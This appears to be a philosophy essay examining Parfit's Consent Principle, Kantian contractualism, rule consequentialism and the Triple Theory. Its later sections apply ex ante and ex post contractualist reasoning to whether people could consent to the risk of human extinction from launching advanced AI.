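The principle permits you to kill White in *Bridge*, and it may also require you to. If you leave her on the bridge, your choice affects the five people on the track, so they too must be able to consent. Each of them would die, along with four others, so that one stranger could live, and none of them has a personal or impartial reason to want this. They may believe that it would be wrong to kill White for their sake, but bracketing excludes this belief. Parfit says it is "not clear" that the five could rationally consent to your doing nothing. If they could not, doing nothing is wrong, and you must open the trap-door. He admits that many of us would find this hard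 to believe.

The same reasoning implies that you must save the five in the other two cases. Few people would object to this in *Lifeboat*. In *Tunnel*, it conflicts with the view that you may switch the points but need not.

The five could rationally consent to letting White live only if each had a non-moral reason strong enough for her to accept five deaths, including her own. One of them might have such a reason if she dreaded living with the knowledge that someone had killed White to save her. But if any of the five lacked one, she could not rationally consent, and leaving White alone would still be wrong. We could avoid this conclusion by letting the five appeal to the wrongness of killing. But then an opponent of euthanasia could appeal to its wrongness too, and the test would again add nothing to the moral beliefs of whoever applied it.

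### When the sacrifice would be yours

The principle can also make severe demands on the person who acts. In Parfit's variants of *Earthquake* without rescuers, it may require you to save Black even if you or your child would lose a leg. Parfit shows in *On What Matters* that the same problem arises in everyday life. You could spend $200 on an evening's entertainment, or give it to an aid agency that would use it to save a poor person from death or blindness. That person could hardly consent to your going out. If you give the money away and consider going out next week, there will probably be someone else you could save. In these cases you may have sufficient reason to do what the principle condemns, since Parfit thinks you could rationally keep your leg. He accepts that people sometimes have sufficient reason to act wrongly, but also suggests that the principle may be too demanding.

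*What We Owe to Ourselves* quotes a passage in which John Taurek raised a similar problem earlier. Either B will lose his arm or C will die, and someone must choose which. If B may choose to keep his arm, Taurek asks, why may a third person not make the same choice? The Consent Principle cannot explain the difference, because C would die whether B or a third person made that choice, and she would have the same reasons to refuse consent. Any explanation must appeal to the fact that B is deciding whether to lose his own arm, but the principle depends only on whether the people affected could consent.

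Parfit's weaker fallback principle, on which failing the test only counts strongly against an act, could soften these demands. It would also help in *Bridge*, where one could say that the five's reasons to refuse count strongly against leaving White where she is, but that the duty not to kill her is stronger. The weaker principle does not otherwise protect White, because it changes only what follows when an act fails the test, and killing her passes.

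### What the principle leaves open

Suppose that we know exactly what each possible act would bring about, and that Parfit is right that everyone could always rationally accept the best outcome. The Consent Principle then never forbids producing that outcome. It can still forbid acts with worse outcomes, as when it forbids the rescuers to save your leg and let Black die, but it does not forbid all of them. If White has 40 years left and the stranger has 41, either could rationally give up her life for the other, so the principle permits you to save either. Act consequentialism requires you to save the stranger. Given Parfit's premise, the principle therefore permits everything that act consequentialism permits, as well as some acts that act consequentialism forbids. If a developer somehow knew that an AI system would kill a thousand people and save a million others, and that this was the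 best outcome available, building it would not violate the Consent Principle.

This does not imply that she may build it, or that you may kill White. Parfit says that killing White may well be wrong, but that we would have to explain this in some other way. One familiar explanation is that you would be treating her merely as a means, which Kant's Formula of Humanity also forbids. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick assumed that we do this whenever we harm people without their consent to achieve some aim.

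Parfit disagrees, arguing that you can harm someone as a means without treating her *merely* as a means. Suppose a faulty machine is about to kill you. If you make it destroy one of Blue's fingers, you will live but be completely paralysed. If you make it destroy two, you will be unharmed. You destroy only one, because you think it would be wrong to destroy the second. You have harmed Blue as a means of saving your life, but someone who regarded her merely as a means would have destroyed both fingers. Parfit also imagines that you open the trap-door in *Bridge* and then run to the track, intending to save White by throwing yourself in front of the train. You would clearly not be treating her merely as a means, and he thinks this would be true even if you arrived too late. So you could kill White without treating her merely as a means, and if killing her was wrong, it must have been wrong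 for some other reason.

He prefers what he calls the **Harm Principle**, on which it is wrong to harm people without their consent unless this is the only way to achieve some good aim and the harm is not too great, given how good the aim is. Unlike the Consent Principle, this principle gives weight to White's actual refusal. It may also imply that killing her is too great a harm to be justified by saving five lives. But it allows killing when enough is at stake. In Parfit's example *Catastrophe*, a nuclear power station is about to explode and kill a million people, and you can prevent this only by killing Green, who is safe underground. He thinks most people would say that you may kill her. The philosopher Judith Thomson disagrees, because she believes that everyone has an absolute right not to be killed, however many lives the killing would save, although she would let you bruise someone's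 leg to save a life. Those who would kill Green to save a million but would not kill White to save five must think that the harm stops being too great at some number in between. The Consent Principle doesn't help them find that number, since it permits both killings.

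## The argument that Kantian contractualism leads to rule consequentialism

The Consent Principle applies to acts one at a time. When we ask whether White could rationally consent to falling in front of the train, we ignore what would happen if everyone believed that such killings were permissible. But if everyone believed that surgeons may kill one patient and use his organs to save five others, many people would be too frightened to go to hospital, and some would die of illnesses a doctor could have cured. So you might rationally consent to a single killing that saved five people and still have good reason not to want everyone to believe that such killings are permissible.

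Parfit's **Kantian Contractualist Formula** states that everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. Here "will" means roughly "choose", and to accept a principle is to believe that the acts it forbids are wrong and the acts it allows are permissible.

Parfit uses an example of unequal shares to show how choosing a principle differs from consenting to an act. A woman who could accept a smaller share out of generosity to a stranger could not rationally choose a principle that gave smaller shares to women. She would have no reason to want all other women to get less, and giving away what would have gone to them is not generous.

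### How Parfit revises Kant

Kant's Formula of Universal Law requires you to act only on a maxim that you could will to be a universal law. A maxim here is the policy behind an act. Parfit imagines an egoist whose maxim is "do whatever is best for me". He pays his debts to protect his reputation, and he saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward. His policy is bad, but these acts are not wrong, so Parfit drops the appeal to policies.

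Parfit also considers what a person could rationally will everyone to believe, instead of what they could will everyone to do. Kant did nothing wrong by having no children, although he could not rationally have willed that nobody have any. He could, however, rationally have willed that everyone believe childlessness is permissible.

Following a suggestion of Scanlon's, Parfit then asks what *everyone* could will, instead of what the agent could will. In *On What Matters* he imagines a criminal who stays silent while an innocent man goes to prison for his crime. The criminal might rationally will that everyone think such silence permissible, because the situation is so rare that he will probably never be its victim, but the innocent man could not rationally will this. Kant never explicitly appealed to what everyone could will. Parfit thinks this is because Kant assumed that whatever one person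 could rationally will, everyone else could too.

Some critics deny that the result is still Kantian. Morgan, in *Can There Be a Kantian Consequentialism?*, disputes that Parfit's changes to Kant's account are "entirely congenial" to Kant's thinking. McNaughton and Rawling (2014), in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles*, argue that Parfit departs from Kant in his theory of reasons. On their reading of Kant, whether something is a reason depends on a test that is part of practical reasoning itself. The money you would gain by a lying promise is no reason to lie, because your maxim fails the test. Parfit treats reasons as facts that hold before anyone applies a test, and uses them to work out what people could rationally will.

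Parfit compares his revisions to throwing a ship's cargo overboard to save the passengers and crew. That is a fair answer to someone who regrets losing the maxims, but it does not answer this complaint about where reasons come from. McNaughton and Rawling seem to be right about Kant, but their point is about the formula's origin, not its truth. Someone who does not care whether the formula is Kantian can still accept it and everything that follows from it, though Parfit loses a way of persuading Kantians.

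### Choosing for everyone

To apply the formula, we imagine that one person has the power to choose which principles everyone will accept, now and in the future. She knows who she is and how each set of principles would affect her. We then imagine the same of every other person in turn. A principle satisfies the formula if every person could rationally choose it.

In Parfit's thought experiments, no one needs anyone else's agreement, so bargaining power makes no difference. If people had to reach an agreement, Parfit says, those who could manage well without one could hold out for better terms. The rich, for example, would lose nothing if there were no agreement about how much they should give to the poor.

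The American political philosopher John Rawls removed bargaining power in another way. He imagined people choosing principles for self-interested reasons from behind a *veil of ignorance*, where they know nothing about themselves or their circumstances. Parfit complains that this achieves impartiality "crudely, like frontal lobotomy". The veil also does little to protect a few people from great burdens. Behind it, someone might accept a principle that would ruin one person in a thousand, because she would probably be among the other 999. She would find the principle much harder to choose if she knew it would ruin her.

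Rawls wanted an alternative to utilitarianism. He admitted that people who thought they had an equal chance of being anyone could rationally choose the principle that maximized average well-being. So he stipulated that they would know nothing about the probabilities. Parfit replies that believing they had an equal chance would make them just as impartial, which leaves Rawls with no good reason for the stipulation except that he dislikes the utilitarian result.

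### The uniqueness condition

The formula gives useful guidance only if, in most cases, there is exactly one relevant principle that everyone could rationally choose. Parfit calls this the *uniqueness condition*. If there were no such principle, or several that seriously conflicted, the formula would condemn or permit too many acts. Several similar principles would be less of a problem, since people could settle the details in some other way.

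Parfit's example is about sharing. Suppose that ten castaways find a hundred tins of food. Nobody owns the tins or has a special claim to them, for instance by being hungrier than the others, and the total benefit would be the same however they divided them. Parfit's argument then runs as follows:

1. Everyone could rationally choose the principle of equal shares.
2. No one could rationally choose a principle that gave her less than an equal share.
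3. Only the principle of equal shares gives no one less than an equal share.
4. Therefore, this is the only principle that everyone could rationally choose.

The argument depends on Parfit's theory of reasons. If we always had most reason to do what was best for ourselves, each castaway would have to choose a principle that gave him more than the others, and there would be no principle that everyone could rationally choose. The result also differs from that of act utilitarianism, on which the division would not matter and the group could permissibly leave one castaway with nothing. Even Sidgwick, an act utilitarian, thought that utilitarians needed to add a principle of equality in cases like this.

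The example is easy because no one has to weigh fairness against a greater total. Parfit claims only that the uniqueness condition is "often met". He believes the formula also supports non-utilitarian principles in some cases where the total depends on the distribution, but in the lectures he sets these cases aside as too complicated.

### The argument step by step

Parfit's larger claim is that the principles that pass are the optimific ones, those whose universal acceptance would make things go best. The argument in *On What Matters*, which McNaughton and Rawling outline, has these steps:

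1. Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally choose.
2. Everyone could rationally choose whatever they would have sufficient reasons to choose.
3. There are some optimific principles.
4. These are the principles that everyone would have the strongest impartial reasons to choose.
5. No conflicting reasons would decisively outweigh anyone's impartial reasons to choose them.
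6. Therefore, everyone would have sufficient reasons to choose the optimific principles.
7. There are no significantly worse principles that everyone would have sufficient reasons to choose.
8. Therefore, the optimific principles are the only ones that everyone could rationally choose, and everyone ought to follow them.

In the 2002 lectures, Parfit argued for rule consequentialism by assuming that everyone would have sufficient reason to choose the optimific principles. The longer version of the argument derives this assumption from separate claims about impartial reasons and about what might outweigh them, which makes it easier to see where a critic disagrees.

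The formula is about what people could *rationally choose*, while most of the argument is about what they have *reason* to choose, so Parfit needs a premise to connect the two. Someone who falsely believed that she had stronger reasons to refuse the optimific principles could not rationally choose them, even if she had sufficient reason to. Parfit therefore extends his usual assumption of full knowledge to the facts about people's own reasons, so that what is right does not depend on their mistakes about those reasons.

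### Whether some principles are impartially best

There are optimific principles only if some outcomes are better than others in a sense that gives everyone reasons to want them. People who think that all reasons come from desires or from self-interest must deny this, so they would reject the argument at this step. People's moral beliefs must also make some difference to how things go. If everyone behaved in the same way whatever they believed, and the beliefs themselves did no good or harm, no set of principles would make things go better than any other.

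Hooker (2021), in *Parfit's final arguments in normative ethics*, reports Parfit's view that we should judge principles by what would happen if people accepted them, rather than if everyone obeyed them perfectly. Somebody would have to teach these principles, and complicated or very demanding ones take more effort to teach. At some point the extra effort outweighs the gain from better behaviour. Optimific principles are therefore likely to be fairly simple and to require less sacrifice than an ideal agent might make.

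Parfit then claims that everyone would have the strongest impartial reasons to choose these principles. Hooker (2014), in *Must Kantian Contractualism and Rule-consequentialism Converge?*, finds Parfit's notion of impartiality unsatisfactory. Parfit seems to equate impartial reasons with *agent-neutral* ones, which are reasons for everyone and not just for some particular person. But Hooker points out that some agent-neutral considerations are silly and some are not impartial. A theory could give everyone reason to increase the number of round pebbles, or to promote the glory of one royal family, but these reasons would be a poor basis for morality.

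Parfit can partly answer this, since everyone matters equally from his impartial point of view, which rules out favouring the royal family. Hooker's more serious point is that the two theories are unlikely to converge unless the same impartial reasons determine which rules each selects. If a rule consequentialist cared only about total well-being, while people applying the Kantian formula also gave weight to equality, they would select different rules. Parfit avoids this because his definition of the best outcome lets fairness count in both theories. The argument therefore leads to a particular kind of rule consequentialism, and a rule utilitarian, who counts only the total benefit, cannot use it to support her view.

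### Whether anyone could have decisive reasons to refuse

Any set of principles will be much worse for some people than an alternative would be. Parfit imagines a woman, Blue, who would die young, along with the people she loves, if everyone accepted the optimific principles. She therefore has strong personal reasons to choose other principles. Parfit replies that her choice would have enormous effects on other people, because she would be choosing for everyone, now and in the future.

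He begins with money. In a community of a hundred million rich people, there is a referendum on whether each of them should pay a tax of $10,000 for the benefit of the world's poorest. If your vote decided the result, you would lose $10,000 and the poor would gain $1,000 billion. Suppose you have reason to give a stranger's well-being only one-millionth of the weight that you give your own. Even if a dollar did no more good for the poor than for you, their gain would count for a hundred times as much as your loss:

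100,000,000 × 0.000001 = 100.

The same calculation applies to lives. If Blue gives each stranger one-millionth of the weight that she gives herself, a million strangers' lives count for as much as her own. Parfit assumes that the optimific principles would save several million people from dying young. Blue could therefore rationally choose these principles, although perhaps she could also rationally refuse. To deny that she could rationally choose them, he says, we would have to claim that some people have no reason to care even slightly about the suffering and deaths of strangers.

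This argument is much stronger than the one Parfit gives about single acts. A mother might have decisive reasons not to let her daughter drown to save five strangers, but it is harder to believe that she would have such reasons if several million lives were at stake. But the argument also shows that knowing her own position gives Blue little protection. Parfit preferred his formula to Rawls's partly because people would know if a principle placed great burdens on them, yet the formula supports the principles under which Blue dies even though she knows she will bear that burden.

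The argument is weaker when a principle applies only to rare cases. Suppose that cases like *Bridge* will arise only a thousand times in all of history, and that a principle permitting the killings would save about 4,000 more lives than a ban, with no other effects. If White has reason to give strangers only one-millionth of the weight she gives herself, those 4,000 lives together have 0.004 of the weight of her own. She then has decisive reason to choose the ban, but the people on the track have decisive reason to choose the permission, so there is no principle about such cases that everyone could choose. Parfit notices that his argument may not cover principles whose effects differ only slightly, and thinks this is not very important. To settle White's case, he would have to rely on his bolder claim that people could rationally give up their lives to save two strangers.

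The most direct attack is Otsuka's *The Kantian argument for consequentialism* (2009), which disputes Parfit's claim that people would lack decisive reasons to choose principles that support prohibitions on harming, such as a ban on killing White in *Bridge*.

Bracketing rules out the simplest version of this objection, in which people reject the optimific principles because they permit wrong acts. But even if we bracket the wrongness of killing White, someone would still be using her body to stop a train. A critic could say that this fact alone gives everyone a decisive reason to choose a ban on such acts. Parfit allows that people's rights might give us impartial reasons that outweigh the goodness of outcomes, as when we return the rich man's wallet. He denies that such reasons apply in the thought experiment, because the person choosing principles there isn't obliged to choose any particular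 set. The critic can answer that this person is still choosing what people may do to one another, and may have reason to care about that apart from its results.

The ban passes the test only if the five people who would die because of it could also rationally choose it. White's decisive reason to choose it is not enough. If the nature of the killing gives everyone a reason strong enough to make choosing the ban rational and choosing the permission irrational, then the Kantian formula supports a deontological morality and not rule consequentialism. If only White has a decisive reason, the uniqueness condition fails and the formula does not determine what we should do on the bridge.

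### Whether everyone could choose something worse

Parfit still has to show that not everyone could rationally choose principles that would make things go much worse. He argues that these principles would be much worse for certain people. Those people would have both personal and impartial reasons against the principles, so they could not rationally choose them.

This defence is incomplete for principles that affect who will be born. Parfit describes a choice between two energy policies, one of which would greatly lower the quality of life in future centuries. Policies like these change who meets whom and when they have children. The people who would live in those centuries under the worse policy might never have existed under the other one, and if their lives were worth living, the worse policy would not be worse for them. So they would have no personal reason to reject a principle that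 permitted it, while people alive now might have a personal reason to choose it, such as cheaper electricity. Parfit would have to say that the impartial reasons against this principle are decisive on their own. He could plausibly say so, since so many people would have lower-quality lives, but this is a further claim about reasons that he does not defend in the lectures.

If he were wrong about this, everyone might still be able to choose the optimific principles. But they could choose some worse principles too, and the formula would no longer show that we ought to follow the optimific ones.

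### Why act consequentialism fails the test

The people in these thought experiments are choosing what everyone will believe, so they would probably not choose act consequentialism, even though they may give so much weight to outcomes. Parfit argues, following Sidgwick, that if everyone believed it right to do whatever would make things go best, things would probably not go best. People make mistakes about the effects of their acts, often in their own favour. Someone who is short of money and finds a wallet can easily convince himself that he would put the money to better use than the owner would.

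Things would probably go better if people held moral beliefs other than act consequentialism, such as that they should keep promises and return lost property. In that case, some people could not rationally choose that everyone accept act consequentialism, so we should reject it under the Kantian formula. Parfit therefore thinks that act consequentialists can accept the Consent Principle but not the Kantian Contractualist Formula.

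An act consequentialist could reply that her view might be true even if it would be harmful for everyone to believe it. Parfit once defended this reply himself. As Hooker recounts, *Reasons and Persons* treated act consequentialism as a claim about which acts are right, not as a method for making everyday decisions. If a moral principle can be true without being fit for everyone to accept, the fact that nobody would choose act consequentialism for everyone does not refute it. Whether the new argument succeeds against act consequentialism therefore depends on the Kantian formula.

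Rule consequentialism has some of the deontological force that the Consent Principle seemed to lack. If the optimific principles include a ban on killing innocent people, it may be wrong to kill White even when this would make things go best. But the ban depends on its usefulness. McNaughton and Rawling imagine a society so fond of blood sports with human victims that teaching people to give them up would take an enormous effort. The best rules for that society might not forbid them. Someone who believes in a real constraint against killing would count the killing of an innocent person heavily against an act in any society. McNaughton and Rawling add that the most plausible version of rule consequentialism lets people break the rules to prevent a disaster, so its bans are never absolute.

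Rule consequentialists have also faced the objection that their view is incoherent. If all that ultimately matters is how well things go, why follow a rule when breaking it would make things go best? Parfit thinks the Kantian argument supplies an answer. On this argument, breaking the rule is wrong because it violates the only principles that everyone could rationally choose. How good the outcomes are is relevant only to what people have reason to choose. This answer requires us to accept the Kantian formula, but not the claim that outcomes are all that ultimately matters.

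### Whether the formula conflicts with Parfit's theory of reasons

Like the Consent Principle, the formula can imply that an act is wrong even when you have sufficient reason to do it. For example, if the optimific principles required you to save Black's life instead of your own leg, it would be wrong to save your leg, even though Parfit thinks you could rationally do so. A critic may say that Parfit cannot accept this, since he revises or rejects other moral principles that have such implications in important cases.

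The two views are not strictly inconsistent. Setiya explains in *Wrong-making Reasons* that the "ought" in the formula is about moral right and wrong, and does not assume that there is always decisive reason not to act wrongly. In *Conflicting reasons*, Parfit (2016) accepts that we sometimes have sufficient self-interested reasons to act wrongly, but thinks it would undermine morality if we often had *decisive* reasons to do so. The conflict may also arise less often than for the Consent Principle, because principles that demanded great sacrifices would be hard to teach. McNaughton and Rawling note that rule consequentialists such as Hooker permit people to favour their friends and family for much the same reason.

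Parfit could try to narrow the gap further by claiming, as he and Scanlon both do, that an act's wrongness gives us an additional reason not to do it. McNaughton and Rawling object that this counts some reasons twice. Black's interest in living helps to determine which principles people could choose. If those principles make it wrong to save your leg, and this wrongness counts as a new reason to save Black, we have counted her interest twice. If McNaughton and Rawling are right, Parfit must accept that people will sometimes have sufficient reason to ignore the principles he thinks they ought to follow. The argument for those principles would still be sound, but it would give people less reason to obey them.

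### The Triple Theory

Finally, Parfit brings in Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it violates any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. In *Climbing the mountain*, Parfit (2006) combines this with his other results in the **Triple Theory**. On this theory, an act is wrong just when it violates a principle that is optimific, that is the only relevant principle whose acceptance everyone could rationally will, and that no one could reasonably reject. The New York Review of Books reports that he calls the view "Kantian rule consequentialism".

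Parfit suggests that Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists, who think of themselves as rivals, have been climbing the same mountain on different sides, an image he takes from John Stuart Mill. He claims that the best version of each theory, after the necessary revisions, supports the same principles, not that Kant, Mill and Scanlon already agreed. In a later summary, Parfit says he had argued that we have strong reasons to accept the Triple Theory, but not that we ought to accept it. He thought we could justifiably reject it if it conflicted too often with our intuitions.

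If several independent theories agree, this is some evidence that they are right. McNaughton and Rawling reply that these theories agree because Parfit has modified them until they do. Hooker, who is more sympathetic, makes a similar point. Parfit tests moral theories partly by how well they fit our intuitions about particular acts, so it is no surprise that the surviving versions have similar implications. Hooker thinks that Parfit should have added common-sense morality to make a "Quadruple Theory", and notes that Parfit later more or less conceded this. Our shared intuitions therefore explain much of the agreement, which makes it weaker evidence than it first appears. They do not explain all of it, because Parfit also derives rule consequentialism from the Kantian formula by an argument that excludes beliefs about wrongness.

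Scanlon's theory needs the largest changes. Scanlon holds that a reasonable objection to a principle must rest on its effects on a single individual. This excludes appeals to the number of people who would suffer and to *impersonal* reasons, such as the fact that an outcome would be worse even though it would be worse for no one. Parfit wants him to allow both. He argues that, without impersonal reasons, nobody could reasonably reject a principle that permitted the worse energy policy. He suggests that Scanlon could allow impersonal reasons in such special cases and otherwise consider only the burdens that principles impose on people.

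Scanlon objects to admitting impersonal reasons, which would be a significant change from his point of view. His theory is about what people owe to one another, so an objection that no person could make on her own behalf seems to belong to some other part of morality. If he doesn't admit impersonal reasons, his contractualism will conflict with rule consequentialism about choices that affect who will live. The Triple Theory would then lose its Scanlonian part, but the argument from the Kantian formula to rule consequentialism would be unaffected, since none of its premises refers to reasonable rejection.

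## Consent to a risk rather than to a known harm

In *Earthquake* and *Bridge*, everyone knows what each act would bring about, but nobody knows whether superintelligence would kill people or cure them. This causes trouble for the Consent Principle because Parfit, in his lectures, takes "could rationally" to mean "could rationally, if we knew all the relevant facts". He adopts this definition to deal with people who are ignorant of some danger, but how an AI system will turn out is also a relevant fact. People could rationally consent to a launch if they knew the system would cure diseases and harm nobody, but not if they knew it would kill them. Whether the launch passes the test therefore depends on how the system turns out, so a developer can't use the test to find out beforehand whether she may go ahead.

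The definition also gives odd results in hindsight. As Häggström recounts, some Manhattan Project physicists could not quite rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, though their report called further work "highly desirable". The first test went ahead in July 1945. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, so people who knew all the facts would have had no reason to refuse on that account. But this hardly shows that the physicists were entitled to take the chance.

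### Facts, evidence and beliefs

Parfit's later work gives us most of what we need to solve this problem. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, quotes his definitions of several senses of "wrong". An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense if it would be wrong if the agent's beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense if it would be wrong if she believed what the available evidence gives her decisive reason to believe, and these beliefs were true.

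The same distinction applies to what we ought to do. *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity* (Kiesewetter 2012) quotes an example of Parfit's in which you believe you can save your life only by running away from a poisonous snake, when in fact you can save it only by standing still. You ought to stand still relative to the facts, but run relative to your beliefs. What you ought to do relative to the evidence depends on details the example leaves out, such as whether a guide has just told you how these snakes behave.

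Parfit's *Mine Shafts* case shows why the fact-relative sense doesn't help someone who has to decide. Rising water threatens a hundred miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and we don't know which. If we flood only one shaft, we have a 50% chance of saving all the miners and a 50% chance of killing them all. If we flood both, we will certainly save ninety. Parfit thinks we should clearly flood both. But someone who knew all the facts would instead flood the empty shaft and save everyone. So we ought to do something we know is wrong in the fact-relative sense.

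We can apply the Consent Principle to the same case. Suppose that ten of the miners are lower down than the others and will drown if we flood both shafts. If these ten knew everything, they would have decisive reason to refuse, since we could save them without harming anyone else by flooding the empty shaft. Flooding that shaft is the only act that passes the fact-relative version of the principle, but we cannot tell which shaft is empty. If no one knows who is lower down, however, each miner has a 90% chance of surviving if we flood both shafts and a 50% chance if we flood one, and she could hardly refuse the better chance.

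This suggests an **evidence-relative Consent Principle**, on which an act is wrong if someone it affects could not rationally consent to it, given the available evidence about what it might do to her and others.

The wording departs slightly from Parfit's definition of the evidence-relative sense, because Kiesewetter shows that this definition fails in *Mine Shafts*. We correctly believe that the miners are in one shaft or the other. Relative to the facts, we ought not to flood both shafts, so Parfit's definition would imply that flooding both is also wrong relative to the evidence. To avoid this implication, we have to ask directly what people could choose given the evidence, not what they could choose if certain beliefs were true.

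Kiesewetter also raises a deeper problem for Parfit, who holds that only facts give us reasons, and that false beliefs give us merely apparent reasons, which have no force. It is then hard to see why the evidence-relative sense should matter when we decide what to do, as Parfit says it does. The same difficulty affects consent, because if a risky launch will in fact go well, it is unclear what real reason anyone could have to refuse it. One possible answer is that the risk is itself a fact. If the evidence makes it 10% likely that an act will kill you, you have a reason to refuse, even if you would in fact survive. Parfit could accept this only by allowing that some reasons depend on what people are in a position to know.

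### Prospects and outcomes

An appeal to evidence does not settle how to compare people's reasons when an act puts many of them at risk. Followers of Scanlon have debated this at length, and Suikkanen (2019) sets out the two main positions in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. On the **ex ante** view, a person's objection to a principle depends on her prospects before anyone knows how things will go, so she must discount a possible harm by its improbability. On the **ex post** view, her objection depends on what the principle actually does to her. We can often foresee that someone will suffer a certain harm without knowing who, and on this view that person's objection counts in full.

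Johann Frick and Rahul Kumar defend the ex ante view, while Sophia Reibetanz and Michael Otsuka defend the ex post view. Scanlon held the ex post view when he published *What We Owe to Each Other* in 1998, but by 2013 he had accepted the ex ante view.

In Frick's main example, a million children will all die of a virus unless they get a vaccine, and there is time to make only one of two vaccines. The first would certainly save every child's life, but the virus would still paralyse one of each child's legs. The second would give each child, independently, a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. It seems worth taking a 1 in 1,000 risk of death to avoid certainly losing the use of a leg, so on the ex ante view no child has good reason to object to the second vaccine. But about a thousand children would die if we made it. Since death is worse than a paralysed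 leg, the ex post view implies that we should make the first vaccine.

Most people would find this hard to accept. Frick adds that if one child, Clara, were choosing for herself, it would make sense to take the second vaccine, and she would have no complaint if she were unlucky. He finds it odd that the same gamble would become unjustifiable when a million children face it.

Reibetanz has a case on the other side. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. You alone can find and remove the mine, but you will catch pneumonia if you go out. The explosion would be ten times as bad for its victim as pneumonia would be for you. On the ex ante view, each labourer's objection to your staying in bed is only a tenth as strong as your objection to going out:

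0.01 × 10 = 0.1.

So you may stay in bed. Reibetanz thinks this must be wrong, because you know that one labourer will be seriously injured, and not knowing his name doesn't make his injury any less serious. Scanlon's original worry was that a rule might be in everyone's interest beforehand and still be terrible for a few. For example, a society might pick a tiny number of people at random for dangerous medical experiments against their will. Everyone would probably gain from the research. Korbinian Rüger concludes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that contractualists should reject the ex ante view because of its far-reaching implications.

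The most careful argument against relying on people's prospects comes from Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*. Two children are going blind, and a stranger, Teresa, can give them both the same medicine. One medicine would leave both children with considerably impaired sight, which has a value of 0.8, where full sight has a value of 1. The other would give one child full sight and leave the other with a severe impairment, which has a value of 0.65, and each child is equally likely to be the lucky one. The second medicine therefore has a higher expected value for each child:

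(1 + 0.65) ÷ 2 = 0.825.

But Teresa gives some priority to whoever ends up worse off. If she knew which child would be unlucky, she would choose the first medicine, and this would be so whichever child it was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that she should therefore choose it now. If you know that you would rank two options in the same way whatever the facts turned out to be, you should rank them that way already. (This does not count against flooding both shafts in *Mine Shafts*, since the facts there would lead you to flood A in one case and B in the other.)

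This argument seems right, and it shows that appealing to full information can sometimes guide people who lack it. But it works only because Teresa can be sure that one of the children will lose.

### When everyone would die together

Suppose we add a third vaccine to Frick's example. It gives each child the same chances as the second, but there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that it completely protects all the children and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it fails in all of them and they all die. The children's deaths are now perfectly correlated, as deaths in human extinction would be.

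The table compares the two risky vaccines. Its last row uses a proposal from Steuwer (2021), *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, that ex post contractualists should discount the complaint of "the worst-off person", whoever that turns out to be, by the chance that nobody will suffer the harm.

| | Separate risks (second vaccine) | Shared risk (third vaccine) |
|---|---|---|
| Each child's chance of dying | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
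| Average number of deaths | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that at least one child dies | Almost 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Strongest complaint, ex ante | A 1 in 1,000 chance of death | A 1 in 1,000 chance of death |
| Strongest complaint, ex post | Death, hardly discounted | Death, discounted to one-thousandth |

The ex ante view treats the two vaccines alike. The ex post view forbids the second but would let us use the third, since there will probably be no victim. Reibetanz's version has the same result for a different reason, because she lets us anticipate a victim's complaint only when we know that someone will be harmed. Steuwer thinks this version makes too much of the difference between certain and nearly certain harm. If someone will be harmed whether a coin lands heads or tails, it would be strange if everything changed because the coin might land on its edge. On either version, an approach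 designed to protect an unlucky few offers less protection when everyone would be harmed together.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve recognise this limit, saying that their argument implies nothing about cases in which everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated. If the second medicine would either give both children full sight or leave both severely impaired, Teresa would choose it knowing that it would work and avoid it knowing that it would fail. She cannot infer what she would do with full information, so she has to go by the children's prospects. In the case of AI, people's deaths are correlated, but their gains if all goes well may differ a great deal. Disputes about who ends up worse off could therefore still arise in the good outcome, though not if everybody is dead.

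Both approaches therefore lead us to judge the risk of extinction mainly by people's prospects. Whether people could accept a 10% risk, which is a hundred times the risk from the third vaccine, depends on what they would gain from AI and what they would face without it. Suikkanen would also let people object to having lived under a threat, even if the harm never came. So if a dangerous launch went well, people could still complain about the danger, though perhaps not very strongly if they had gained a great deal from the launch.

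Unlike both approaches, Parfit's test lets people consent for the sake of others, which makes separate risks much easier to accept. Suppose a girl is old enough to choose and knows that the second vaccine will kill her. She could still see that almost a million children will walk normally because of it. If this is the best outcome, Parfit would say that she could rationally consent, just as White could rationally send the lifeboat to the five. So his original, fully informed test may give an answer for risks of this kind after all.

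That reply doesn't work for extinction. If AI kills everyone, no survivor's gain offsets the victims' losses, and a person who foresaw this would have neither a personal nor an impartial reason to let the launch go ahead. (A few people might have gained from AI and died of other causes before the disaster, but their gains could hardly make up for everyone else's losses.) Anyone who defends the launch must therefore appeal to a good outcome that might have happened. Parfit's short argument, that people could always rationally accept whatever would make things go best, doesn't support this appeal, because it covers only sacrifices that actually bring about the best outcome. He would need the further claim that people could always rationally accept the gamble with the greatest expected value. *Lifeboat* gives little support for that claim, because White's death is certain to save five people.

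Impartial reasons may also count specifically against a shared risk. If the third vaccine fails, the community loses a whole generation, not just a thousand of its members. If humanity dies out, there will be no later generations. No single victim suffers either loss, so contractualists leave it out when they compare individual complaints, but someone applying Parfit's test may give it weight. She might accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying alone but refuse the same risk of dying with everyone else.

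### Whose evidence counts

The evidence-relative principle requires an estimate of the risk, and informed people disagree widely about it. In August 2025 Häggström judged the current risk of extinction to be "well into the realm of double-digit percentages". Hubinger's 2026 estimate is similar, Soares's is higher, and the sceptics reject all such figures. If someone could rationally accept a 5% risk but not a 20% risk, the principle's verdict depends on which of these people we believe.

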